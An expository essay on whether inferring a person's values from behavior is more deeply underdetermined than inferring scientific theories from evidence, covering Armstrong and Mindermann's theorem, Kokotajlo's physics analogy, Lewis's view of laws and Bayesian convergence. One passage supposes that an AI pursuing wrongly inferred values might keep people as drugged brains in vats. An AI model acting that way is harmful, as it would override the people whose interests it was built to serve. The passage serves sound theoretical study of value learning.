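# Is the gap between behavior and values worse than the gap between evidence and scientific theory?

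## What the theorem says, and the ways evidence can fall short of a theory

People infer what others want from what they do. Economists do this with a method called revealed preference. If a shopper takes pears when apples cost the same, they conclude that she prefers pears. Researchers in artificial intelligence use a similar method, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's goals from their choices, usually so that a machine can pursue those goals for them. Both methods depend on an assumption about how well people's choices serve their goals. That assumption is hard to get right because people forget things, misjudge odds and give in to temptation.

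Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that without any such assumption, even a complete record of a person's behavior is compatible with every possible set of values. Whatever values we ascribe to her, some account of how rational she is makes them fit what she does.

The proof is two lines long and hard to dispute, but people disagree about how much it matters. Critics see it as the problem of induction again. They point out that all inference goes beyond its evidence, and that physicists do not give up on electrons for that reason. Defenders answer that further observation can at least test a scientific theory, whereas no amount of watching a person favors the sensible division of her behavior into values and mistakes over the alternatives. A more radical view is that there is no fact about a person's values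 for the evidence to miss. Judging between these views requires stating the theorem exactly and distinguishing the ways evidence can fall short of theory in science.

### Policies, reward functions and planners

A *policy*, written π, specifies what an agent would do in every situation, including situations that never arise. Speech counts as action, so a person's policy includes the answers she would give to questions about her values. A *reward function* R represents what the agent values by giving each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. A *planner* p takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality, errors and biases. For example, one planner always selects the best action, another does so except when the agent is tired, and another gives too little weight to next year's rewards.

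A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π, that is, if an agent with values R who acted on them as p describes would behave exactly as π specifies. Such a pair is a *decomposition* of the policy. A planner returns a policy for every reward function, not only the agent's own, so the planner that describes a greedy man also determines what he would do if he were generous. Much of the difference between planners is in hypothetical cases like this, which do not arise in the man's actual behavior.

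To make the observer's task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume perfect knowledge of both the policy and the environment. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong's plainer version of the argument, notes that such an observer has nothing more to learn from watching.

**Theorem 1.** For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

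*Proof.* Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

The second half of the theorem, which is if anything easier, is that for every planner that returns π for some input, there is a reward function that makes it do so. Together, the two halves show that compatibility puts no restriction on the reward function and very little on the planner.

### Five readings of Alice

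Alice orders dessert whenever a waiter hands her the menu, which has photographs. She never buys sweets at the shop, where they sit in plain boxes at the back. Suppose these are the only two situations in her life, and in each she can either buy something sweet or not. Her policy is then to order dessert at the restaurant and buy no sweets at the shop.

Most people who know her would say she wants to eat healthily but gives in when she sees food. This is the *intended decomposition*, the compatible pair that matches careful human judgment about what a person wants and where she errs. The table lists it first, followed by four rivals. The numbers are the scores each reward function gives to her possible actions.

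| Reading | Order dessert | Decline dessert | Buy sweets | Leave without | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values health but yields to food in view (intended) | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | Takes food that is in view; otherwise picks the highest score |
| Values sweets but fails to get them at the shop (sign-flipped) | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | Takes food that is in view; otherwise picks the lowest score |
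| Has no values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Orders dessert and leaves without sweets, whatever the scores |
| Wants exactly what she does | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Picks the highest score |
| Reliably acts against what she wants | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Picks the lowest score |

Each row yields the same policy. On the intended reading, she orders at the restaurant because of the photographs, and she leaves the shop because leaving scores +1 and buying scores −1. The sign-flipped planner also takes the dessert in view, and at the shop it picks the action with the lowest score, which is now leaving. The planner in the third row doesn't use the scores. In the fourth row, ordering and leaving are the two actions that score 1, and the planner picks the highest score. In the last row, they score −1, and the planner picks the lowest.

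The second row comes from a construction that works for any planner p. The negative of p, written −p, reverses the sign of whatever reward function it receives and then does what p would do, so −p(R) = p(−R). If −p receives a reversed reward function, the two minus signs cancel, so −p(−R) = p(R). Every decomposition therefore has a *sign-flipped pair* with the same behavior and opposite values. The last three rows are *degenerate decompositions*, which anyone can build from Alice's policy alone.

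The choice of row has practical consequences, which can be measured by *regret*, or how much worse an action turns out, by a given reward function, than the best action available. On the intended reading, Alice has a regret of 2 at the restaurant and none at the shop, so a helper would keep dessert menus out of her sight. With the signs flipped, she gets what she wants at the restaurant and makes her mistake at the shop, so a helper would fill her cupboards with sweets. If she has no values, or wants exactly what she does, her regret is zero everywhere and she needs no help.

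Suppose a helper must decide whether to keep sweets in Alice's kitchen without knowing which row is right, and the scores of the first two rows apply there too. Stocking the kitchen risks a regret of 2, and so does leaving it bare. Tossing a coin lowers the expected regret to 1 whichever row is right, and no strategy guarantees a lower expected regret. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general result from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who proved in 2017 that for any policy an agent adopts, some reward function gives it a regret of at least half the worst possible.

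The ambiguity remains even without the degenerate rows. Armstrong gives an example in which every reading is plausible. A simple machine presses one button over and over. If an outsider presses a switch, the machine changes to a second button, and if the outsider presses the switch again, it changes back. The machine may want to press the first button, and the switch forces it to press the second. It may want to press the second, and the switch removes whatever was stopping it. Or the switch may change what it wants. The machine's program is short, but reading all of it doesn't settle which reading is right.

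### What a complete record of behavior does rule out

Behavior does carry information, as a small example shows. Suppose the only thing that matters about a reward function is which action it ranks higher in each of Alice's two situations. There are then four kinds of reward function and four possible policies. A planner assigns a policy to each kind of reward function, so there are 4⁴ = 256 planners and 1,024 pairs of planner and reward function. Observing Alice's policy eliminates the 768 pairs that predict something she does not do. The remaining 256 include exactly 64 for each kind of reward function, so an observer who began by treating all pairs as equally probable is no closer to knowing what Alice wants.

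The same point holds in terms of *likelihood*, the probability that a hypothesis gives to the observations actually made. If the planner and the reward function are independent, the likelihood of a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. The first factor is 1 when the pair is compatible with π and 0 when it is not. So the likelihood of "Alice values health" is simply the prior probability of all the planners that would turn a concern for health into her behavior. Without P(p), the probabilities that the observer gave to planners before seeing anything, the sum has no value. Armstrong's *reward learning summary* adds the converse, that one cannot get any idea of the planner either without assumptions about the reward. This is slightly too strong, since Alice's policy does exclude a planner that would buy the sweets no matter what she valued.

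Once the observer assumes a planner, behavior becomes informative. If Alice always picks the highest score, then her reward function must rank ordering above declining and leaving above buying, and only one of the four kinds does. Inverse reinforcement learning usually works this way. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes inference from behavior alone as fundamentally underdetermined unless one assumes a correct map from rewards to behavior, and proposes learning the link between the two from tasks whose rewards are already known.

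Some ambiguity remains even when the observer knows the right planner, meaning how the expert chooses actions, but it is much milder. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result for this case: the expert's behavior determines the reward function only up to an added term Φ(s) − βE[Φ(s′)]. Here Φ is any bounded function of the situation s, β is the discount factor for later rewards, and E[Φ(s′)] is the expected value of Φ in the next situation s′. What the term subtracts at one step is, on average, added back at the next. Over the agent's whole life, the added terms therefore cancel except for an amount fixed by where the agent started, so they never change which action is best.

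When Armstrong and Mindermann called their ambiguity worse, they were comparing it with older ambiguities of this family. Doubling every score, for instance, doesn't change anyone's preferences. Other ambiguities disappear after observing an optimal agent in enough different environments. But uncertainty about the planner can reverse the ranking of every action, and observing more environments may not help, because the constant planner in the proof works for any policy, however many environments the policy covers.

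Computer scientists call results like Theorem 1 No Free Lunch theorems. Such results usually stop being a problem if we assume that simpler hypotheses are more probable. The paper's second claim is that this assumption doesn't help here, because some of the degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit the policy, the sign-flipped pair is about as simple as the intended one, and the intended pair is probably more complex than the degenerate ones. Theorem 1 does not depend on this second claim.

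### How evidence falls short in science

*Underdetermination* means that the evidence does not settle which of several hypotheses is true. In an example from *underdetermination in science*, a passenger waiting for a late train cannot tell whether the engine has failed, the staff are short or a signal has broken, because the empty track looks the same in each case. Kyle Stanford's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who spends ten dollars on apples at one dollar each and oranges at two. The bill rules out six oranges, but she may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. The bill gives one equation with two unknowns, as p(R) = π does for p and R, although one can find out which fruit she bought by looking in the bag.

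The most general way for evidence to fall short is that there is not enough of it yet. David Hume raised this difficulty in 1739, and Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs his argument with the example of bread. All the bread people have eaten has nourished them, so they expect the next loaf to do the same. They are assuming that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic cannot prove this assumption, because a poisonous loaf involves no contradiction. Experience cannot support it without circularity, because every argument from past experience to future cases already relies on it.

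Nelson Goodman's riddle of 1955 shows that even "go on as before" does not pick out a single prediction. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, a gemologist has examined many emeralds before some time *t* and found every one green. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald she has examined is therefore grue as well as green, so her evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". But if all emeralds are grue, the next new emerald she examines after *t* will be blue. No stone has to change color for this to happen, because, as Chow points out in *Goodman's original definition of grue*, the definition depends on when people examine a stone. In a world of grue emeralds, people would simply examine the green ones first. The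 mention of a date does not set "grue" apart from "green" either, since someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Norton (2003), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, traces the riddle's novelty to this perfect symmetry and argues that the same symmetry defeats the riddle.

The first new emerald examined after *t* decides between green and grue. Philosophers call underdetermination *transient* when it reflects only the evidence people currently have, and *permanent* when no possible evidence would end it. Transient underdetermination can still be a problem. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points on a graph, and though each new point eliminates infinitely many of them, infinitely many remain. Stanford thinks that science has repeatedly been in a comparable position. For example, the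 evidence physicists had for Newton's mechanics also supported theories that nobody had yet thought of, including the one that replaced it. He thinks this recurring predicament undermines confidence in current theories as much as permanent underdetermination would.

Permanent underdetermination requires the rivals to be *empirically equivalent*, meaning that they predict exactly the same observations. The usual example is Newton's physics with the universe as a whole either at rest or drifting at a constant speed. Philosophers disagree about how many serious theories have such rivals, but Alice's behavior has many interpretations that agree on everything she does. Whether she will still order dessert next year is a problem of the first, inductive sort, which Armstrong and Mindermann set aside by assuming the observer knows her entire policy.

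The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a failed prediction shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is false, but not which one. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, he discusses an experiment by Otto Wiener. F. E. Neumann had supposed that the vibrations in a polarized ray of light are parallel to its plane of polarization. Wiener worked out that, if so, certain light and dark bands should appear when two beams cross. They did not appear, and he concluded that Neumann was wrong. Duhem objected that Wiener's prediction also depended on many other assumptions, including that the average kinetic energy of the vibrations measures how bright the light is. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's hypothesis by measuring brightness with potential energy instead.

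Philosophers call this *holist* underdetermination, because hypotheses can be tested only as a group. Astronomers met it in the nineteenth century when Uranus deviated from the path that Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory, supposed that there was an unknown planet, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury deviated too, they postulated another planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and Einstein later explained the deviation. Astronomers could not have known from the discrepancies alone that they should revise the list of planets in one case and the theory of gravity in the other, and they needed later observations to find out.

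A reward function is in much the same position as Neumann's hypothesis. "Alice values health" implies nothing about desserts until someone adds a planner, and if the prediction then fails, one can always blame the planner. Duhem also discusses the view of his contemporary Édouard Le Roy that no experiment could contradict the law that freely falling bodies accelerate uniformly, because physicists would say that any body that accelerated differently was not falling freely. "Alice does what she wants" can become true by definition in the same way, as it does in the degenerate reading in the fourth row of the table, where the scores copy her behavior. Duhem replied that physicists who measure a slight irregularity in an apparently free fall can still either look for a hindrance or give up the definition and build a different mechanics.

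Armstrong and Mindermann called their result an instance of Hume's gap between what is and what ought to be, with behavior on one side and the reward function on the other. They did not present it as a case of Duhem's problem or of Hume's problem about bread. Their critics see it as an ordinary problem of induction. Is Alice's case like the unfinished notebook of emeralds, like a pair of theories that no observation could separate, or like a hypothesis in optics that nobody can test alone?

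## The view that this is the ordinary problem of induction

The critics who compare Alice's case to the unfinished notebook of emeralds start from the premise that nobody learns anything from evidence alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann would hardly dispute. Alice's observers need an assumption about her rationality, but people also need an assumption before they can expect bread to nourish them, and they rely on it anyway. On this view, the theorem is true but no cause for alarm.

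### Why all learning needs an assumption

Hume found no argument for the assumption about bread, which Henderson calls the Uniformity Principle, so he asked what makes people rely on it and answered that it was custom. Someone who has always felt heat near a flame expects heat from the next flame, and can no more suppress that expectation than stop loving a benefactor. Hume considered this habit a natural instinct and thought it might serve people better than reasoning would. Bertrand Russell was more troubled, writing that if the problem has no solution, "there is no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity".

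Computer scientists class Theorem 1 as a No Free Lunch theorem. These theorems began as a mathematical form of Hume's problem, and David Wolpert proved the best known of them in the 1990s. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) traces them back to Hume and Goodman and gives a version that can be proved by counting. If each of *n* inputs has one of *k* possible outputs, there are *kⁿ* functions from inputs to outputs. A learner who has seen the outputs for *m* inputs can discard every function that gets one of them wrong, which leaves *kⁿ⁻ᵐ*. Among these, each possible output for the next unseen input occurs equally often. So if the learner began by treating all functions as equally probable, each possible output has probability 1/*k*, whatever the learner has seen.

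Five loaves of bread, each of which either nourishes or poisons, have 2⁵ = 32 possible histories. After four nourishing loaves, two histories remain, and the learner gives even odds that the fifth loaf nourishes or poisons. The odds for the fifth loaf were also even before the first loaf, and they would be even after four poisonous ones.

Now suppose the learner starts by giving a probability of 1/2 to the baker's loaves being all alike, split equally between "all nourishing" and "all poisonous", and spreads the other 1/2 evenly over the 32 histories. The history with five nourishing loaves then starts with a probability of 1/4 + 1/64 = 17/64, and the history in which only the last loaf is poisonous starts with 1/64. After the same four nourishing loaves as before, these are again the only two histories left. The learner now gives the fifth loaf a 17/18 chance of being nourishing, or about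 94%, because its starting assumption has changed.

Statisticians differ over where to put such an assumption. A Bayesian states it at the outset, as a prior probability for each hypothesis. A frequentist starts without one but has to propose hypotheses to test, one after another. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* argues that choosing which ones to propose introduces the assumption.

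In another common form of the theorem, all learning algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible data sets. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) objects that this average gives every world the same weight, even though patternless worlds vastly outnumber structured ones. If one assumes some general bias toward structured environments and picks the simplest theory that fits the data, one can prove that induction works. It argues that without any such bias, general intelligence would be futile, which contradicts experience. Hume would have replied that he had already ruled out such appeals to experience as circular.

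*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) defends learning without making any claim about what the world as a whole is like. It points out that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model the user chooses, and that mathematicians can prove these algorithms do well relative to that model. For instance, someone who fits a straight line to a set of points can have good reason to think the result is close to the best straight line, without any reason to think the true relationship is linear. Inverse reinforcement learning fits this description well, with the planner as its model.

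### The same reply for Alice

One of Armstrong's critics argued that no algorithm can do well in an arbitrary environment, but people are still intelligent because their environment isn't arbitrary. Similarly, the critic argued, if we assume that human values are simple and that people are quite good at acting on them, we can deduce something substantial about what people want.

Alice's two situations show how this could work. Her observer learned nothing about her values from her policy because all 256 planners had equal weight, just as the learner who gave all 32 histories equal weight learned nothing about the fifth loaf. Suppose the observer instead gives half the initial probability to the planner in the intended reading, which takes food in view and otherwise picks the option with the highest score, and spreads the other half evenly over all 256. If the four kinds of reward function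 start out equally probable, Alice's policy now raises the probability that she prefers to leave the shop without sweets from 1/2 to 5/6. The probability that she really wants the dessert stays at 1/2, since the favored planner would order it whether or not she wanted it. A sensible friend who had seen her in only these two places might reach much the same conclusions.

An observer who favored the sign-flipped planner would become equally confident that Alice wants the sweets. Similarly, a learner who started out half convinced that the baker poisons only the fifth loaf would, after four good ones, be about 97% sure that the next would be poisonous. In both cases a bad assumption leads to a bad conclusion, and no rule of logic excludes that assumption. The theorem's defenders base their main argument on the fact that the fifth loaf will show which learner was wrong, whereas nothing Alice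 does will show which observer was.

Armstrong thought that the critic's two assumptions would give the wrong answer. The simplest values are no values at all. And if "quite good at acting on them" means that people choose the best action apart from random slips, then any mistake they make regularly will look like a preference. If Alice orders dessert every time she sees the photographs, for example, this assumption implies that she loves dessert. Armstrong agreed that a model with a proper account of human biases would avoid this, but he thought that whoever wrote it would already have done all the hard work.

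The critic then made the weaker claim that the assumptions would at least take an observer from meaningless values to wrong ones that correlate with the right ones. A machine that pursued those wrong values might keep people as drugged brains in vats, which is bad but closer to what people want than a world of paperclips. Armstrong did not accept this either, as he expected that a limit on how complicated human rationality may be, combined with random slips, would still produce meaningless values.

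Neither of them tested these predictions. The dispute is also narrower than it looks, because both agreed that some assumption would be enough and differed over how much it must contain. "Loaves from one baker are alike" takes one sentence to state, while an account of which human habits are mistakes might take many books.

Armstrong also suggested how people manage without the library. They constantly work out what others want, and other people mostly agree with the results, because evolution has given them very similar assumptions about one another's values and lapses. This is close to Hume's view that induction rests on a shared instinct rather than an argument. A defender of the ordinary view can argue that if custom is a good enough basis for expecting bread to nourish, it is also good enough for thinking that Alice wants to be healthy.

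### Laws and initial conditions

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who now forecasts AI development, made the most developed argument that the gap between behavior and values is the ordinary problem of induction. He objected that Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning proves too much, because physics would fail by the same standard.

Let *E* be the complete history of the universe. A physicist explains *E* by applying a law *L* to initial conditions *C*, so that *L(C) = E*. This has the same form as *p(R) = π*, where the law corresponds to the planner *p* and the initial conditions to the reward function *R*. The degenerate decompositions also have counterparts in physics.

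| Kind of pair | For Alice | For the universe |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | She values health but yields to food in view | The real initial conditions and the real laws |
| Everything in the rule | She has no values, and the planner lists what she does | The universe starts empty, and the law lists every event |
| Everything in the input | She wants exactly what she does, and the planner picks the highest score | The initial conditions already contain every event, and the law does nothing |
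| Two reversals that cancel | Her values and her planner are both sign-flipped | The initial conditions are inverted, and the law inverts them back |

All the pairs in the last column fit the history of the universe perfectly, but they would be poor guides to anything else. Kokotajlo asked what would have happened if somebody had posted the nuclear launch codes on the internet. Suppose the universe started empty and the law lists every event. The law produces the same list however we change the start, so no missiles fly. Suppose instead that the initial conditions contain every event and the law does nothing. If we insert the posting of the codes, the rest of history stays the same, and again no missiles fly. A program that used either theory to advise a government would report that posting the codes is harmless.

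Nobody concludes from this that physicists cannot find the laws of nature. Physicists ignore such theories, and most philosophers of science would be unimpressed by someone who cited them as a reason to doubt physics. Kokotajlo argued that the mere existence of degenerate planners is likewise no reason to doubt that people can find out what Alice values. He disputed the paper's second claim, about simplicity, but not Theorem 1. He proposed that the intended pair might be the simplest way of generating a person's behavior. He suspected that simplicity would prove insufficient for other reasons, but he thought the paper's argument had not shown it.

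Philosophers of physics construct rivals like these in earnest. In *The Simplicity of Physical Laws*, Chen (2022) takes James Clerk Maxwell's theory, in which charged particles move through an electromagnetic field, and replaces the field with an enormously complicated law that specifies the values the field would have had at every place and time. The particles move as before, so every experiment whose outcome shows up in the arrangement of particles has the same result. In a second example, Chen replaces Einstein's equation for gravity with a law that permits only the actual history of spacetime, down to the smallest detail, which is almost the same as Kokotajlo's law that lists every event.

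Chen rejects such rivals because they are complicated, and admits that observation does not support this preference for simplicity. According to *Laws of Physics* (2023), simpler propositions are more likely to be laws, other things being equal, and this principle is fundamental and not justified by anything else. This helps Kokotajlo's case. If physicists rely on a principle that they cannot derive from observation, then Armstrong and Mindermann's demand for such an assumption does not yet distinguish human values from physical laws.

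### What an unlimited physicist could finish

Armstrong's first answer to Kokotajlo was that every physical theory he knew of has a clear division between laws and initial conditions, whereas nobody has found a natural way to divide behavior into values and rationality. Kokotajlo granted that the division in physics is much simpler but thought this irrelevant, since he had claimed only that degenerate divisions exist in both cases.

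The division in physics is also less obvious than Armstrong suggested. Earman and Roberts (2005), in *Contact with the Nomic*, mention that all the planets in Newton's *Principia* go around the sun in the same direction. Newton's theory treats this as a fact about how things happen to be arranged, but a rival theory could make it a law. Evidence could help in this case, though, because a single planet going the other way would refute the rival.

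Armstrong's second answer was a thought experiment about a reasoner with unlimited intelligence and infinite data. This reasoner could finish the work of physicists, who want to predict what happens in the world and what would happen in other circumstances. It could also work out Alice's policy, which is everything she does and would do. But it would still have to choose how to divide that policy into values and rationality, with no data left to collect.

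In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong makes his own comparison with physics and explains why he thinks the physicist can stop there. Suppose that invisible angels push every particle around exactly as Einstein's general relativity predicts. No observation could favor Einstein's theory over the angel theory, but a physicist could use either one for every calculation, so it makes no practical difference which is right. Armstrong separates this from the case of two theories that agree on the data so far but may disagree later, such as "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Hume's problem is of this second kind, and it doesn't arise for a complete policy, which already specifies what the agent would do in every situation.

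Kokotajlo replied that physicists want more than predictions. Even if they knew every event that will ever occur, they might still want to know what would have happened if somebody had posted the launch codes. To find out, they would need to separate the laws from the initial conditions, change the conditions and apply the same laws again. People often ascribe goals to someone in order to predict what that person will do, but Alice's observer can already predict what she will do and still wants to separate out her goals. Kokotajlo asked for physics to be treated the same way, with a physicist who knows the whole history and still has to separate the laws from the initial conditions.

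One reply was that a good predictor can answer such questions without the division. It could take everything observed so far, add a video of someone posting the codes, and predict what comes next.

Another argument was that physicists can find the right division by experiment, because an experiment makes a hypothetical case actually happen. If we wonder how a pendulum would swing from a greater height, we can lift it higher and let go. Kokotajlo objected that an experiment, like any other observation, shows only what actually happens. Once somebody has lifted the pendulum, its new height is no longer hypothetical. The reply was that the new height had still been an open possibility before the pendulum was lifted.

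Kokotajlo was right that experimental results are events too, and that a law listing all events would include them. But he did not address why people run experiments. Dewar and Weatherall (2026), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, describe how Hans Christian Ørsted discovered in 1820 that electric currents affect magnets. Others had placed a compass needle at right angles to a wire and seen no movement when the current flowed. Ørsted placed the needle parallel to the wire, and it swung until it was perpendicular. As far as anyone knows, no experimenter had tried that arrangement before. A physicist who thought of the law as a list of events could have added Ørsted's result afterward but could not have predicted it from the earlier entries. Physicists today can predict what a needle will do next to a wire they have not yet built.

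Laws and planners also differ in what experiments can reveal about them. The same laws have operated on many different starting conditions. Ørsted could see where the needle pointed before and after he switched on the current, then move it and try again. A planner turns values into a policy, but Alice provides only one policy, and nobody sees her values. To study her planner as Ørsted studied the needle, somebody would have to give her different values, know what they were, and watch what she did.

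Kokotajlo could answer that this matters only while the experiments continue. Once history is over, the law that lists every event fits everything Ørsted and his successors ever did. Whether a physicist who knew the complete list would have anything left to find out depends on what a law of nature is.

### Whether the events fix the laws

The philosopher David Lewis thought that the totality of events settles what the laws of nature are. We can organize the truths about the universe into many different systems of axioms and theorems. A system that lists every event is very informative but far too long, while one whose only axiom is "things exist" is short but nearly useless. On Lewis's *best-system* view, as *Humean Supervenience in the Light of Contemporary Science* (2009) states it, a generalization is a law if it appears in every true system that best balances simplicity and strength (informativeness).

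Chen discusses the philosopher Ned Hall's imaginary physicist, who knows every event in the history of the universe and nothing else. If Lewis is right, and if one system is clearly the best, this physicist can work out the laws. The list of events is itself far too complicated to be the best system. The physicist can then use the laws to say what would have happened if somebody had posted the codes.

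Real physicists are worse off, since they have observed only a small part of history and have to guess the rest. Chen stresses that they need a preference for simplicity to do this, even if Lewis is right about what laws are. But on Lewis's view, their uncertainty about the laws comes entirely from events they have not observed, which is Hume's problem about bread on a larger scale. Alice's observer has no behavior left to observe, so on this view someone inferring values is not in the same position as a physicist.

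Many philosophers reject Lewis's view and hold that laws are something more than the events, so two universes could contain the same events but have different laws. Marc Lange, whom Earman and Roberts quote, finds this unsurprising, because laws also concern what would have happened in circumstances that never arose.

Earman and Roberts construct two theories that agree on everything except whether some generalization *L* is a law or merely true. Maxwell's four equations provide a real example. Two of them imply that if the other two hold at any one time, they hold at all times. So one physicist may believe that all four are laws, and another that only the two with this implication are, while the other two happened to be true at some moment and have therefore been true ever since. If laws are something beyond the events, no observation could favor either physicist. Hall's physicist would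 then know everything that ever happened but not the laws, just as Alice's observer knows everything she does but not what she values.

Here Kokotajlo's analogy works, but it no longer supports the claim that the difficulty is ordinary. Earman and Roberts consider the objection that arguments like theirs prove too much, since past observations also leave the future open and nobody stops making predictions because of that. They agree that it would be absurd to demand evidence against every alternative before believing anything, but their argument is more limited. Someone who expects the next loaf of bread to nourish them takes a risk, because they may eat it and find out they were wrong. But believing that *L* is a law, and not merely true, is a "sham" risk, because nothing could ever reveal the mistake. Evidence can support only what the theory that *L* is a law shares with the theory that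 *L* is merely true. Likewise, Alice's behavior supports only the claim that either the intended pair or its sign-flipped twin is correct.

So the analogy fails if Lewis is right about laws, and if he is wrong, it ties Alice's case to a different problem from Hume's. A critic might accept that because physicists evidently live with the problem. Earman and Roberts don't accept it, because they think scientists discover laws from evidence. They conclude that the events must fix the laws after all.

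A critic could try the same move with values and define Alice's values as the ones that appear in the best system for her behavior. Her policy would then fix her values by definition. But Lewis's standard balances simplicity against strength, and all five readings of Alice are equally strong, since each implies everything she does. The critic would have to choose among them by simplicity alone, and it is hard to find a simpler reading than "she wants exactly what she does."

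Dewar and Weatherall think that experiments make no sense on Lewis's view, and their main example also suggests a fairer comparison between Alice and physics. They imagine a universe with three kinds of particle, called rock, paper and scissor. Paper has often met and destroyed rock, and scissor has often met and destroyed paper, but rock and scissor have never met. A scientist named Lucy prepares to bring them together, but the universe ends just before she does. On the most straightforward version of Lewis's view, there was never a law about rock and scissor, so Lucy had nothing to discover. Dewar and Weatherall find this absurd, since scientists run experiments because they think there is already a fact about what would happen.

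Lucy's universe has a complete record of events, but the record does not include the result of her experiment. Alice's policy has no such omissions, because it covers situations that never arise. Kokotajlo compared the policy to a history of the universe, which covers only what does happen. A fair comparison would give the physicist the outcome of every experiment that anyone could have run, from every possible starting arrangement. Lucy would then know what happens when rock meets scissor, and the rest of us would know what would have followed the posting of the codes. This would rule out both of Kokotajlo's degenerate theories, since the law that lists the actual events would give the wrong outcome for almost every other start, and the law that does nothing would give no outcome until somebody had written it into the initial conditions. The physicist would have the laws, or at least everything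 that anyone uses them for.

Alice's observer has known her whole policy all along and still has five readings to choose from. Her policy turns situations into actions, much as a physical law turns starting conditions into outcomes, so the closest equivalent to the policy in physics is the law itself. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns dividing the policy further, into two parts that nobody observes separately. The parallel in physics would be a law that physicists know completely but still cannot divide into its parts.

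## The view that the gap is worse because no observation can narrow it

Those who think Alice's case is worse than ordinary induction can agree with Kokotajlo that every learner must start with some assumption. But they argue that nothing Alice does can expose a bad assumption about her planner, whereas the next loaf can expose a bad assumption about bread.

### How observations change the odds

Bayes' rule makes the difference exact. If H₁ and H₂ are rival hypotheses and E is a new observation, then

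P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)].

The left side gives the odds between the hypotheses after the observation. The right side multiplies the odds before the observation by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of E under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. The observation affects the odds only through this ratio. If E is equally probable under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

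Suppose someone considers a hypothesis a thousand times less probable than its rival, then makes ten independent observations, each twice as probable if the hypothesis is true as if the rival is. Each observation doubles the odds, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the two are now about equally probable. Ten more such observations would put the hypothesis ahead by about a thousand to one. But if each observation is equally probable on both hypotheses (a likelihood ratio of 1), the odds stay at a thousand to one against the first, no matter how many observations the person makes.

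In induction, a single observation can also correct a bad start. A gemologist might begin by thinking "all emeralds are grue" a million times more probable than "all emeralds are green". But the grue hypothesis gives a probability of 0 to a new emerald being green after the switch date, so one such emerald refutes it.

Any two decompositions compatible with Alice's policy give a probability of 1 to everything she does, so the likelihood ratio between them is always 1. The ratio would still be 1 if Alice sometimes chose dessert by tossing a coin, because every compatible decomposition would have to give her choices the correct probabilities.

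The problem does not depend on Armstrong and Mindermann's unrealistic assumption that the observer knows the whole policy. Suppose Alice faces a third situation, in which a waiter recites the desserts and there are no photographs. An observer who has seen her only with the menu and at the shop doesn't know what she will do, and can learn something by watching. If she declines, that rules out the hypothesis that she likes dessert, with or without pictures, and always picks what she likes. The intended reading still fits, because with no food in view its planner picks the option with the highest score, which is declining. Its sign-flipped twin also fits, because its planner picks the option with the lowest score, and flipping the signs makes that declining too. If she had ordered, both would have failed.

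Watching Alice reveals her policy by ordinary induction and eliminates every pair that predicts something she doesn't do. But for every pair, there is another that makes the same prediction in each new situation, so the odds between the two never change, even if the observer sees every meal.

Alice's behavior can also change the odds between reward functions, as opposed to pairs, but only because of what the observer already believed about planners. The observer who favored the intended planner and the one who favored the sign-flipped planner both started with even odds on whether she wanted the sweets at the shop, and they disagreed only once they had a complete record of her behavior.

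### How far data can make up for a bad start

In prediction, people who start with different assumptions tend to converge. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who proposed a general theory of prediction in 1964, later proved a strong result of this kind. His predictor considers every hypothesis that a computer program could express about how a sequence of observations arises. It gives each a starting weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for that hypothesis, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. In the form that *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives, the bound is

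Σₜ E[(M(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) − μ(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁))²] < K(μ) ln 2 + a constant.

M is the probability that the predictor assigns to the next observation, and μ is the true probability. The sum of the expected squared errors over the entire future is finite, so the errors must shrink toward zero.

To see why, suppose a 100-bit program generates the observations without any randomness. The predictor gives this program a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so it must give the actual sequence a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, however long the sequence becomes. That probability is the product of the probabilities it gives to each successive observation. Whenever it gives the actual next observation a probability of 1/2 or less, the product falls by at least half, so this can happen at most 100 times. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, proves a general version, in which a hypothesis's low starting weight *w* adds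 a one-time extra loss of at most −log *w*.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a badly chosen language, the same program might take 1,100 bits, and the predictor could then make 1,100 bad predictions instead of 100. The bad predictions would still end, because a program that translates between the two languages has a fixed length, so the choice of language can add only a fixed amount to the bound.

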